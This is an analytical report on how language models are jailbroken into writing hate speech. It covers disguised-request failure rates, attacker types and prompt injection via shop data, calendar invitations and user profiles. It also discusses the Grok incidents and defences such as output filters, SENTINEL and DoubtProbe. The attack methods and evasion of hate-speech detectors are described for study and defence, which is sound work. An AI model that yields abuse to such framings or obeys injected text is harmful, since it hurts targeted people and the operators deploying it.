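| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | 30–48 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 61–76 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 53–73 |
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 64 |

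A developer's score on plain requests poorly predicts how its models handle disguised ones. Moonshot's models did better than xAI's on the plain requests but worse on the poems. Qwen3-Max was about as safe as the Claude models on plain requests but failed on more than half of the poems.

The poetry paper's text is unreliable on some of these comparisons, so its tables are safer to use. According to the text, the Claude models fail on 45–55% of the hand-written poems, but the rates in the table are 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 55% may be a slip, since it is also Sonnet's share of *safe* answers. The range given in the text for Google's Gemini models is 90–100%, but the rate in the table for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 75%.

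The paper's claim that closed models had no systematic advantage over open ones, whose weights anyone can download, has a similar problem. From its table, the average failure rate on the hand-written poems works out to about 49% for the 13 closed models and 76% for the 12 open ones. But the whole difference comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, since the other seven closed models also average 76%. So the paper is right that closing a model doesn't protect it, even though the averages it cites are lower for closed models.

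Resistance to one disguise doesn't carry over to others either. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the AILuminate poems but to 25.5% of the humanities rewrites. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 8.9% to 55.6%. Some of the increase may come from the instruction to mark doubtful answers unsafe, but probably not most of it. Training a model to refuse harmful poems would fix its score on poems but might not help much with other disguises.

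Comparisons between individual models are rough because, judging by the percentages in the appendix, most models appear to have received only about 45 disguised hate requests each (15.9%, for example, is 7 out of 44). With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs from about 8% to 29%, which includes the 24.4% measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models are therefore statistically indistinguishable, although both can be distinguished from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

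### Hate and weapons on the same models

The appendix also shows that failure rates vary by topic, which the averages hide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the disguised requests about indiscriminate weapons, but failed on 16% and 24% of those about hate. Meta's Llama 4 Scout failed more often on weapons (80%) than on hate (48%).

This seems to be a general pattern. Of the ten models with the lowest overall failure rates, eight did worse on hate than on weapons, compared with only four of the other 21. Each category has so few prompts that any single comparison could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

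The most likely explanation is that developers who put the most work into safety training prioritized weapons. That would be sensible, because overcautious refusals about weapons turn away far fewer honest users than those about hate. If this explanation is right, a very low jailbreak rate for weapons is weak evidence that a model resists attacks that elicit toxic language, and the rates for hate may stay higher on the best-defended models even as those models improve.

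Some of the "failures" on hate may also be defensible answers to a scholarly task, which are probably less common in the weapons category.

### Do everyday phrases have the same effect?

These tests compare plain requests with elaborate rewrites, so they don't show whether smaller changes in wording would also weaken refusal. A small test from June 2026 suggests that smaller changes mostly don't. The tester put one of nine short phrases in front of 440 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that models should refuse, and left the requests unchanged. The phrases included flattery, a threat, a claim of urgency, an appeal to guilt and an instruction to answer like an expert.

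The test covered six open models, a small and a large one from each of three families, and repeated each request 16 times. Only the instruction to answer like an expert reliably raised compliance, by about 18% for the Llama models and 40% for the Qwen models. These are relative changes, so a 40% rise would take a model from complying with 10% of requests to 14%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, all nine phrases lowered compliance, by 28% to 41%.

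These results don't measure hate speech specifically, because they aren't broken down by type of harm. The phrases aren't indirect attacks either, since they leave the harmful request in plain view, but they are a useful comparison. The gpt-oss models became less compliant when the prompt added flattery or urgency, but they failed on more than half of the humanities rewrites. This fits the view that the models fail because the request is disguised, not just because the wording is unusual.

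It also suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to get past a refusal just by being pushy. The expert instruction is an exception, which is worrying because honest professionals routinely write that way.

### Newer models

The humanities test included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and much of the public evidence on them comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model and report their own safety tests.

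According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That claim is based partly on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that covers biology, violence and cybersecurity but not hate.

That set also favors the new model, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly on them. To test whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that was not used in training. It also ran attackers that could adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models there too. It would plausibly also do better than GPT-5.4 against disguised requests for hate speech, though the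 improvement might be smaller than for weapons.

The card does mention hate in a test that combines disallowed text with images. Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in that category, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also ran tests on difficult conversations based on real use, in which Astra did as well as its predecessor or better. Those conversations come from cases that existing models were handling badly, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The tests also leave out the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products. OpenAI has since released newer models, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

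Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful answers to single-message harmful requests, while refusing fewer legitimate requests than most recent models. That result covers many kinds of harm. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Icaro Lab ran its tests through such interfaces, so its failure rates for the Claude models may be higher than an ordinary user of the app would see, though they may be about right for someone who builds a product on the model without adding safety instructions.

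Outside testers have also examined some newer models, but for harms other than toxic language. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models only on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

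An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker with little expertise. A skilled attacker could find many more attacks, and FAR.AI held some attacks back.

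The developers rank in roughly the same order as in the humanities test, where models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted disguised hate requests much better than those from Google and xAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in both tests, giving unsafe answers to 68% of the disguised hate requests. Knowing who developed a new model is therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting how it will handle such requests. The dollar figures don't apply to hate requests, because a developer can protect a model against weapons requests with filters that look for dangerous technical content, which a hateful speech doesn't contain.

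## Who would use these attacks on a deployed system, and what harm would follow?

A hateful paragraph may do little harm to the person who asked for it, but it can frighten the person who receives it and disgrace the company whose chatbot wrote it. The harm from an attack therefore depends on who the attacker is and where the text ends up, which attack success rates don't measure.

### One toxic reply or a universal jailbreak

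In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes a one-off toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, which reliably yields accurate harmful information over many exchanges. His team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to the effort companies put into safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. This gap explains how a model can look robust in its system card while people are already posting its toxic replies online.

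A harasser can succeed with a lower success rate than someone building a weapon, who needs many correct answers and may not recognise a wrong one. A fairly low rate is enough because the harasser needs only one reply and can judge it at a glance. The best-defended model in the humanities test gave unsafe answers to about 16% of disguised hate requests. If an attacker tries ten framings and each has an independent 16% chance of working, at least one will work about 83% of the time.

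### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Aim | Access needed | Cost | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a grudge | Abuse to send to one person | An ordinary chatbot account | Minutes | The recipient |
| An organised group | Hateful posts in bulk | An API, or a model on the group's own computers | Very little for the text, more for accounts and for evading moderation | The people attacked, and bystanders on the platform |
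| A screenshot hunter | Evidence that a chatbot will write something vile | Any public chatbot | Minutes | The operator |
| A hostile intermediary | An assistant that abuses its own user | Control of an app, its data or a message that the assistant reads | Anything from one calendar invitation to running an app | The person asking |
| An agent hijacker | A hateful post under a company's name | A way to get text in front of an agent that posts in public | Minutes, once somebody has found a weakness | The people named, bystanders and the operator |

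Users with a grudge are probably the most common attackers and the hardest to study, because their victims are outside the conversation and may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers have paid less attention to online harassment than to slurs, stereotypes and profanity, although harassment is widespread.

Some users try to get a toxic reply so they can post a screenshot of it. The reply doesn't hurt them, so the first harm is to the operator's reputation. The screenshot can also hurt the group it insults, because far more people see it than would have seen the conversation. If it leaves out the earlier messages, viewers can't tell whether the chatbot produced the abuse after one plain question or forty attempts at manipulation. A journalist who publishes the whole exchange avoids this problem and may expose a real fault.

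### Wrapping somebody else's message

A hostile intermediary could use these attacks against a person who has asked for nothing harmful. Suppose a shopper asks an online shop's chatbot to compare pears with bananas. The shop's software adds product information and sends the combined text to a language model. The shopper doesn't see the additions, and the company that runs the model can't tell which words the shopper typed. Anyone who controls the additions can wrap the question in an instruction to be abusive.

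Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, tested such attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 50 shopping questions. Without an attack, no answer was toxic. Human reviewers found toxic content in 78–84% of GPT-3.5's answers and 88–100% of GPT-4's when the shop's database contained hostile text, which an outsider might manage to plant. With a hostile system prompt, which requires control of the app, the figure was 100% for both models.

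These rates are no longer current, but researchers still study the threat. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses system prompts that order a model to insult the people a user mentions. It pairs these prompts with 51 user messages that also invite an aggressive answer, so its users are less innocent than the shopper.

Wrapping doesn't fit the formal definition of an indirect prompt attack, because the model would have answered the plain request and the wrapper changes the goal. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that some jailbreak prompts made ChatGPT answer harmless questions abusively, but describes harm to ordinary users as unlikely because such prompts are hard to develop. That reasoning holds when each user would have to write the attack, but not when a hostile app developer can write it once for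 everyone who uses the app.

An outsider may not need access to the app. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers carried out an indirect prompt injection by putting hostile text in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title and produced abuse. The paper describes the harm as primarily psychological. In its discussion of phishing, it argues that people trust Google's assistant more than an email or a text message. That trust may also make abuse from a familiar assistant more upsetting than abuse from a stranger.

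### Grok in July 2025 and August 2026

The best-known case of a deployed chatbot posting hate speech was mainly the operator's fault. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible. They told the bot not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. Grok therefore took its cue from earlier posts in a thread, even when those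 posts were hateful.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI altered Grok's public instructions so that the bot would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek adds that Grok's training material probably contributed. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, xAI's instructions pushed the bot towards offensive posts.

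Musk blamed users as well, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some people probably did bait it, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Users also don't need to disguise their requests to a bot that follows the tone of a hateful thread. Like most of the Tay episode, this wasn't an indirect prompt attack, because the bot had few refusals to get around.

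The harm fell mainly on people who had not baited the bot, including the Jewish users it targeted and anyone else reading the threads. xAI had to apologise and take the bot offline for a time. The company also said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), which suggests that earlier checks on the bot's posts were missing or too weak.

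A year later, users did attack Grok. In August 2026 it posted false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination, then blamed a prompt-injection fault, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but IBTimes UK also traced the posts to users who had exploited the text of their profiles. This was the agent hijacker's attack carried out on a real system. It took almost no effort, and the posts appeared under the name of the victim's own product.

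### Tests by anti-hate organisations

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run several tests of chatbots, most of which involved no attack. For the index announced in ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 exchanges with six models between August and October 2025. They designed the exchanges to resemble those of average users, "not bad actors". Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reported that Grok came last, with 21.

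The models did worst at summarising documents. Some summaries gave arguments for a hateful theory with no counterargument or mention of its harm. Some models also wrote antisemitic lines for a video script when asked fairly directly. A model can score low for failing to rebut a prejudice as well as for writing abuse, so the index doesn't measure toxic output alone.

ADL's *The Safety Divide* comes closer to an attack because its researchers acted as malicious users, sending ten prompts, ten times each, to 17 open models. They ran the tests in September 2025 and published the results that December, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). Some prompts used mild framings, such as a student's question or a request for part of a book.

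The study's most quoted figures are 44%, for requests about synagogue addresses and gun shops, and 68%, for requests about untraceable guns. The figure most relevant to toxic language is 14%, the share of responses to a request for Holocaust denial that were harmful (about 24 of 170). The study didn't include plain versions of the framed requests, so it can't show whether the framings made any difference.

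The scoring in ADL's study is also crude. A program searched the responses for words such as "racist" and "weapon", which appear in condemnations of racism and violence too. ADL acknowledges this problem, and people reviewed some of the results. Answering a harmful prompt isn't always a failure either, because ADL itself says that a safe model should engage with users and redirect them. Yet it reports with alarm that no model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

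In July 2026, ADL reported that the most widely used chatbots were all worse at recognising and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. The finding may have nothing to do with attacks, but it suggests that attackers would need to disguise their prompts less in some languages.

Registers of AI incidents can make laboratory tests look like real attacks. The register run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes an entry on the verse experiment, titled *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content*. The entry classifies the experiment as an incident that directly led to harm but identifies no victim, and a program wrote the explanation for that classification.

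### Did real hate campaigns use jailbroken chatbots?

Hateful material made with AI reaches large audiences. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examined 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that the organisation had confirmed to be antisemitic. Together, they had over 30 million views. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounted for 79.2% of the posts, so most of the material was probably video and images rather than plain text. Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, and those that stayed up were mostly implicit in their antisemitism, using coded language, jokes or a label such as "satire".

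CyberWell chose the posts itself, so the figures don't measure how common such material is. They also don't show that anyone who made it had to get past a model's refusal.

GPT-4chan, the clearest example of a language model producing hate text in bulk, needed no jailbreak. It was trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *HateBench* that bots using it made 15,000 posts in one day, about a tenth of all posts on the board. They also found custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public store that users had set up to express hatred, including one with ready-made buttons for writing social media posts. Setting up a custom version this way looks much more like persona framing than GPT-4chan does, but the availability of these bots isn't evidence of a campaign.

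None of these cases documents a hate campaign that depended on jailbreaking a chatbot. Such a campaign could easily go unnoticed, because readers can't tell from a hateful post what prompt produced it.

### Does a jailbreak add anything?

The counterfactual argument is that jailbreaks for toxic text do little harm because attackers can get the text in other ways. People can write abuse themselves, and did in large quantities before chatbots existed. Shen and colleagues cite 19,253 antisemitic tweets sent to journalists during the 2016 US presidential campaign. An attacker who wants a machine to do the writing can use an open model with its safety training removed.

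"Uncensored" models are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original ones uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, often in formats that run on a home computer, so deleting the original no longer removes the model. A tool released in late 2025 lets people remove safety training with a single command, and uploads of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models, including Telegram chatbots.

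GPT-4chan made 15,000 posts in a day. At 66 words each, the average in Shen and colleagues' samples, they would come to roughly 1.3 million tokens. One company sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. Even if output cost ten times as much, generating the day's posts would cost less than three dollars.

Jailbreaking a mainstream model can hardly be cheaper than using an uncensored one, and it adds refusals and the risk of losing the account. Jailbreaks did once greatly increase how often mainstream models produced hateful text. In Shen and colleagues' data, 340 of 3,672 outputs (9%) were hateful without a jailbreak and 3,301 of 7,344 (45%) with one, although half the prompts asked for something positive or neutral. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and a group with an uncensored model doesn't need a jailbreak.

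The harder problem for a campaign is keeping its posts online. Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts that three hate speech detectors all caught, and used programs to reword the texts. The best program got about 97% of them past each detector. They also asked the language models to write subtler hate speech, which is closer to an indirect attack. That fooled some weak detectors, but the better ones still caught it.

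A strong model could use a victim's job, family and old posts to write a more wounding message than a harasser could write alone. Open models can do this too. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the researcher Rambhatla describes the leading ones as "often not too far behind the best closed models". But much of the uncensored supply consists of small models that run on laptops, and these probably write less convincingly. A hosted assistant that can search the web may also save the harasser some research. Attacking a deployed model therefore gives the harasser a modest advantage, because a cruel message doesn't have to be well written.

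**Translation.** Jailbreaking a commercial model may help attackers more when they don't speak the victim's language. Large commercial models handle many languages well, while small open models often write awkwardly in the less common ones. ADL's Persian results suggest that commercial models' defences can also be weaker in those languages. No study cited here directly compares jailbreaking a commercial model with using an open one, so this remains a guess.

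An uncensored model can't replace a deployed system when the harm depends largely on the words seeming to come from a trusted brand. A model on a laptop can write the same words as Grok, but it can't post them from Grok's account. A screenshot of its output wouldn't embarrass anyone, and a child using a school's reading app wouldn't come across it.

Even where abusers could run another model instead, that doesn't fully excuse developers who leave these attacks unblocked. Many people who would type an insult into a chatbot on impulse wouldn't install another model, so a refusal may stop some casual abuse. An operator can also notice a persistent harasser and close the account, which nobody can do to someone running a model at home. But stopping every jailbreak for toxic text would do little to prevent organised hate, because organised groups could run their own models.

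### How the product changes the ranking

The same reply can be anything from a nuisance to a serious failure, depending on the product. The ranking below is a judgement based on who is likely to read the output.

| Product | Greatest concern | Next | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's app | Hostile text that reaches the child | A child who wants abuse to send to a classmate | Bulk production |
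| Customer-service bot | Screenshots | Hostile text hidden in reviews or other web content | Bulk production |
| Companion bot | Abuse of the person asking | A user who wants abuse to send to somebody else | Bulk production |
| Raw API | Hostile apps and bulk production | A user who wants abuse to send to somebody else | Screenshots |

In a children's app, the child entering the prompts most needs protection, and harm to the operator matters much less. Ordinary failures may matter more than attacks, since ADL's index found hateful output in response to fairly direct prompts. If a child gets the app to insult a classmate, the classmate is harmed too.

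Someone who attacks an airline's or a shop's chatbot is more likely to want a screenshot of a toxic reply beside the company's logo than help with harassment. Many of these bots are poorly protected. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins let a visitor forge earlier parts of the conversation, including messages that appeared to come from the site's owner. Such forgeries made the bots three to eight times as likely to do things they weren't meant to do, such as write computer code.

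Kaya and colleagues found that about 13% of the online shops they checked had exposed their chatbots to text written by outsiders, such as customer reviews. A stranger could use such text to reach other customers through the chatbot. Only 125 of the 200 sites they sampled had a working chatbot. They showed how an attack could get in, but they didn't test for toxic language, so their results don't measure how often an attack would produce abuse.

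A companion bot plays a friend or partner, often for months, so an insult from it may hurt more than the same words from a shop's customer service bot. A lonely user may also use a persona to make the bot cruel and then be hurt by what it writes, which makes the user both attacker and victim. On services that let people publish characters for others to talk to, a malicious author can add a hostile prompt to every conversation users have with the character.

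A raw API gives software developers direct access to a model. They expect unpolished output, so one toxic reply does them little harm. The main danger comes from the apps they build, because one hostile app can reach thousands of people who never see its instructions. For bulk text, though, the argument that attackers could get the same output elsewhere is also strongest for raw APIs.

### What the law asks of operators

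In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their services will spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights. After Poland complained about Grok, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that X had to do this for the chatbot, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026). These duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a small shop's chatbot. What counts as illegal hate speech depends largely on national law, and much toxic language is legal. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't prohibit toxic replies as such.

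The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users can see one another's content. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take it down when they learn of it, and protect children from some legal material, including abuse based on race or religion. A hateful post falls under these rules even if a chatbot wrote it. But as passed, the Act could leave out a chatbot that talks privately with one user and doesn't search the web. Ministers said in February 2026 that they would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

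US law requires much less. The First Amendment protects most hate speech, though not true threats, and no general federal law requires an operator to stop a chatbot from writing it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it's unsettled whether this covers text a company's own model writes. California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026, mainly to deal with suicide, sexual material shown to minors and users who don't realise they are talking to a machine.

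Two legal disputes over images made with Grok raise the question of who should be responsible for a model's output. Masnick and Bode's blog Techdirt reported in July 2026 that xAI was suing a user over sexual images of children, while other people were suing xAI over images of them made without their consent.

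## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A deployed chatbot can check for and stop a hateful reply at several points, and a framing that gets past one check may fail at the next. Each check also blocks some honest users. Checking the reply is the most promising defence against toxic language, because an attacker can disguise the request but succeeds only if the reply contains the abuse.

### The path of a message

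Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a two-page speech by a bigoted character in a novel. An input filter, usually a separate classifier, checks the message first and can block it before the main model finishes a reply. If the message passes, the main model may refuse. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what the user wants. An output filter then checks the reply. The operator can also monitor the account over days or weeks and ban a user whose messages keep setting off the other defences.

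A refusal rate usually combines these layers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated them using the status codes that providers return. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six models. About 600 were harmful, and most of the rest only looked harmful. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and its input filter stopped another 794 prompts. Filters blocked far fewer prompts for the other models (146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example). Output filters acted only four times in the test.

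Opus 5's input filter blocked 16.3% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 17.4% of the supposedly harmless prompts in another. The most likely explanation is that the filter covers a few dangerous subjects, such as weapons and hacking, rather than harm in general. If so, it does little against hate speech, which the other layers of defence have to catch.

In theory, several weak layers can add up to a strong defence. If the input filter misses 80% of disguised attacks, the model answers 40% of those that remain, and the output filter misses 20% of the resulting replies, only 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 6.4% of attacks succeed. False alarms add up too, so three layers that each stop 2% of honest requests would together stop about 6%. These figures assume the layers fail independently, which they probably don't.

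### Input filters that react to toxic words

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *OTTER*, tested the effect of replacing the most toxic-sounding words in harmful prompts. They used a program to replace a few words in each of 457 AdvBench prompts that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. The average toxicity score fell from 0.87 to 0.13.

The paper's main result is that the average success rate on four GPT models rose from 7.0% to 84.0%. The only detailed results supporting the 84.0% cover 50 prompts on GPT-4o. Another version of the method, tested on all 457 prompts and all four models, averaged 75.6%.

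Both figures probably overstate how much harmful text the models produced. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. Jordan tried a similar phrase-matching test and found errors in both directions. The test put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to judges, and Opus 5's at 7.0%, compared with 11.5%. Some of the reworded prompts may also have stopped making the original request, since the only check was an automatic similarity score. Most of the prompts concern fraud and hacking, and only 20 concern hate, of which 19 succeeded. The models are also old.

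But OTTER is good evidence for the narrower point that filters based on toxic wording can miss the intent. Golchin and Wetter found much the same of the models' own refusals.

OTTER also suggests that input filters and refusals tend to fail on the same prompts. Reworded prompts with toxicity scores below 0.1 avoided refusal 93.6% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The filter and the models seem to react to many of the same words.

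### Asking the model to work out the purpose

Intention Analysis, a defence that uses reasoning, has the model identify the purpose of a request before answering it. When Xu and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model, nine kinds of attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, though two of them still worked 16% of the time. The attacks used AdvBench requests, so the results cover many kinds of harm.

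In another of the survey's comparisons, the method refused 32.4% of safe prompts, compared with 8.0% when the model had no added defence. Two other defences reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but they did so by refusing every safe prompt as well. A defence's success rate against attacks therefore means little without the share of safe prompts it refuses.

Stronger models should be better at working out a user's purpose, but they still can't tell a novelist from a harasser who types the same words.

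### Learning from collected attacks

Developers also collect attacks and train their models or filters to recognise them. But a model trained this way may learn the form of the attacks rather than what makes them harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5's strong resistance to attacks in verse didn't fully extend to other literary forms, though this may have a different cause.

Training a model to refuse attacks can also teach it to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. A common remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless request in the same style. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a filter that doesn't require retraining the model. The filter keeps a memory of attack strategies, and each entry describes what to block and what similar requests to allow. When a message arrives, the filter looks up the most relevant entries, discards those that don't apply, and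 uses the rest to allow or block the message.

They tested it with six types of attack based on HarmBench, which covers several kinds of harm. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the six, including those for three filters trained in the usual way.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77–94 | 1–2 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 29–67 | 3 |
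| WildGuard | 25–50 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner | 8–61 | 7 |
| MEMBRANE | 0–22 | 3–6 |

MEMBRANE had an advantage here because its memory already held examples of these attacks. In a fairer test, Choi and colleagues left one type of attack out of the memory and then tested MEMBRANE against that type. Between 13% and 47% of the harmful prompts got through. GuardReasoner had let fewer through on three of the six types and more on the other three, so MEMBRANE's lead on unfamiliar attacks is much smaller than the table suggests.

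The filter blocked more attacks once it could learn from the new ones as they arrived. The share of persuasion attacks that got through fell from 46.6% to 27.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. When the system guarded an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), the same kind of learning cut the success rate of persuasion attacks from 73.9% to 34.5% but raised false refusals from 5.1% to 17.0%.

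Pairing attacks with harmless requests seems to reduce false refusals. Without the paired learning, the average false refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 15.3%. Persuasion was the hardest type of attack to stop. This is a concern for defences against toxic language, because persuasive prompts and most framings suited to eliciting abuse read like ordinary prose.

### Comparing the intention with the answer

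Two defences from 2026 try to recover the hidden request instead of recognising known attacks. The first, SENTINEL, uses the model's reply as a clue because, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reactivating Alignment*, the reply to a successful attack tends to match what the attacker really wanted, however elaborate the prompt.

SENTINEL cuts the prompt and the partly written reply into short overlapping pieces and compares their meanings numerically. Pieces of the prompt that closely match pieces of the reply get high weights, and the decoration around them gets low ones. It then drops the low-weight words at several different cut-offs, which leaves *K* shortened versions $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the conversation. It measures how strongly each one activates the model's refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the internal pattern linked to refusing, and stops the reply if the average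 is above a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{h}(z_k)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} > \tau$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(z_k)$ is the model's internal state when it processes $z_k$. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, which should produce false alarms on about 2.5% of them.

SENTINEL cut success rates to between 0% and 7.3% across seven types of attack and four older open models. The success rate of one attack on a Mistral model fell from 90.3% to 0.7%. On ordinary prompts, the false alarm rate was 1.6–3.1%, close to the target. On borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the models refused 21–34% with SENTINEL and 2–16% without it.

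Those borderline false alarms matter more for toxic language than for most harms. SENTINEL deliberately removes the framing around a request, which for a novelist is the story itself. Without the plot and characters, a request for a villain's speech looks exactly like a request for hate speech. HarmBench wouldn't reveal this problem, because it contains no legitimate requests from novelists.

The other defence, DoubtProbe (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has a language model reduce the request to a structured outline, rebuild the request from that outline alone, and check what is missing. A request hidden in fragments or code tends to lose something in the process. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original request.

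With DoubtProbe, the success rate of attacks hidden in code fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. On JailbreakBench, a more varied set of attacks, it fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. This difference makes sense because a story survives being summarised and rebuilt, so the second check probably has to catch most attacks that use fiction. The false alarm rate was about 2%, even on OR-Bench, but the SENTINEL tests used different models and may have used different OR-Bench prompts.

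### Why the reply is a good place to look

An attacker can frame a request in almost any way but has much less freedom over the reply, which must contain the abuse for the attack to succeed. If a reply passes the lifting-out test, meaning it is still abusive when read without the framing, a filter can in principle recognise the abuse from the reply alone.

This argument is weaker for other harms. Recognising a weapons recipe takes technical knowledge, and an attacker can collect the recipe in pieces that each look innocent. But an ordinary reader can usually recognise a threat or a dehumanising sentence, which has to appear whole to do its damage.

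So far, the argument rests mostly on reasoning. None of the studies cited here measured how well a deployed output filter stops disguised requests for hate speech, and the output filters in Jordan's test acted too rarely to provide evidence either way.

### What an output filter misses

An attacker who expects an output filter can ask the model to express contempt politely. Older toxicity classifiers missed nearly all such text, and current language models should do much better. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) tested HateBERT, then a leading hate speech detector, on messages written by GPT-3.5. HateBERT did worse on these than on older, simpler test sentences in 10 of 13 hateful categories, partly because GPT-3.5 often wrote hate without slurs or swearing. Training on more examples doesn't always help. A version of HateBERT with extra training on implicit hate did even worse,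 labelling most of the messages harmless.

Coded spelling is a cruder way to evade a filter. If the reply replaces letters with symbols, a person can still read the insult, but a filter that matches words may miss it. A filter can convert unusual spellings back to normal ones before checking, at the risk of misreading innocent text. A language model used as a filter can often recognise the altered words without this step.

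Quotation causes the opposite error, since a filter that checks only the reply may block a history lesson for the slogans it quotes. The operator could have the filter check the whole conversation to take context into account, but it may then also allow slogans that a harasser requested under the pretext of a history lesson. For a children's app, checking only the reply is probably better.

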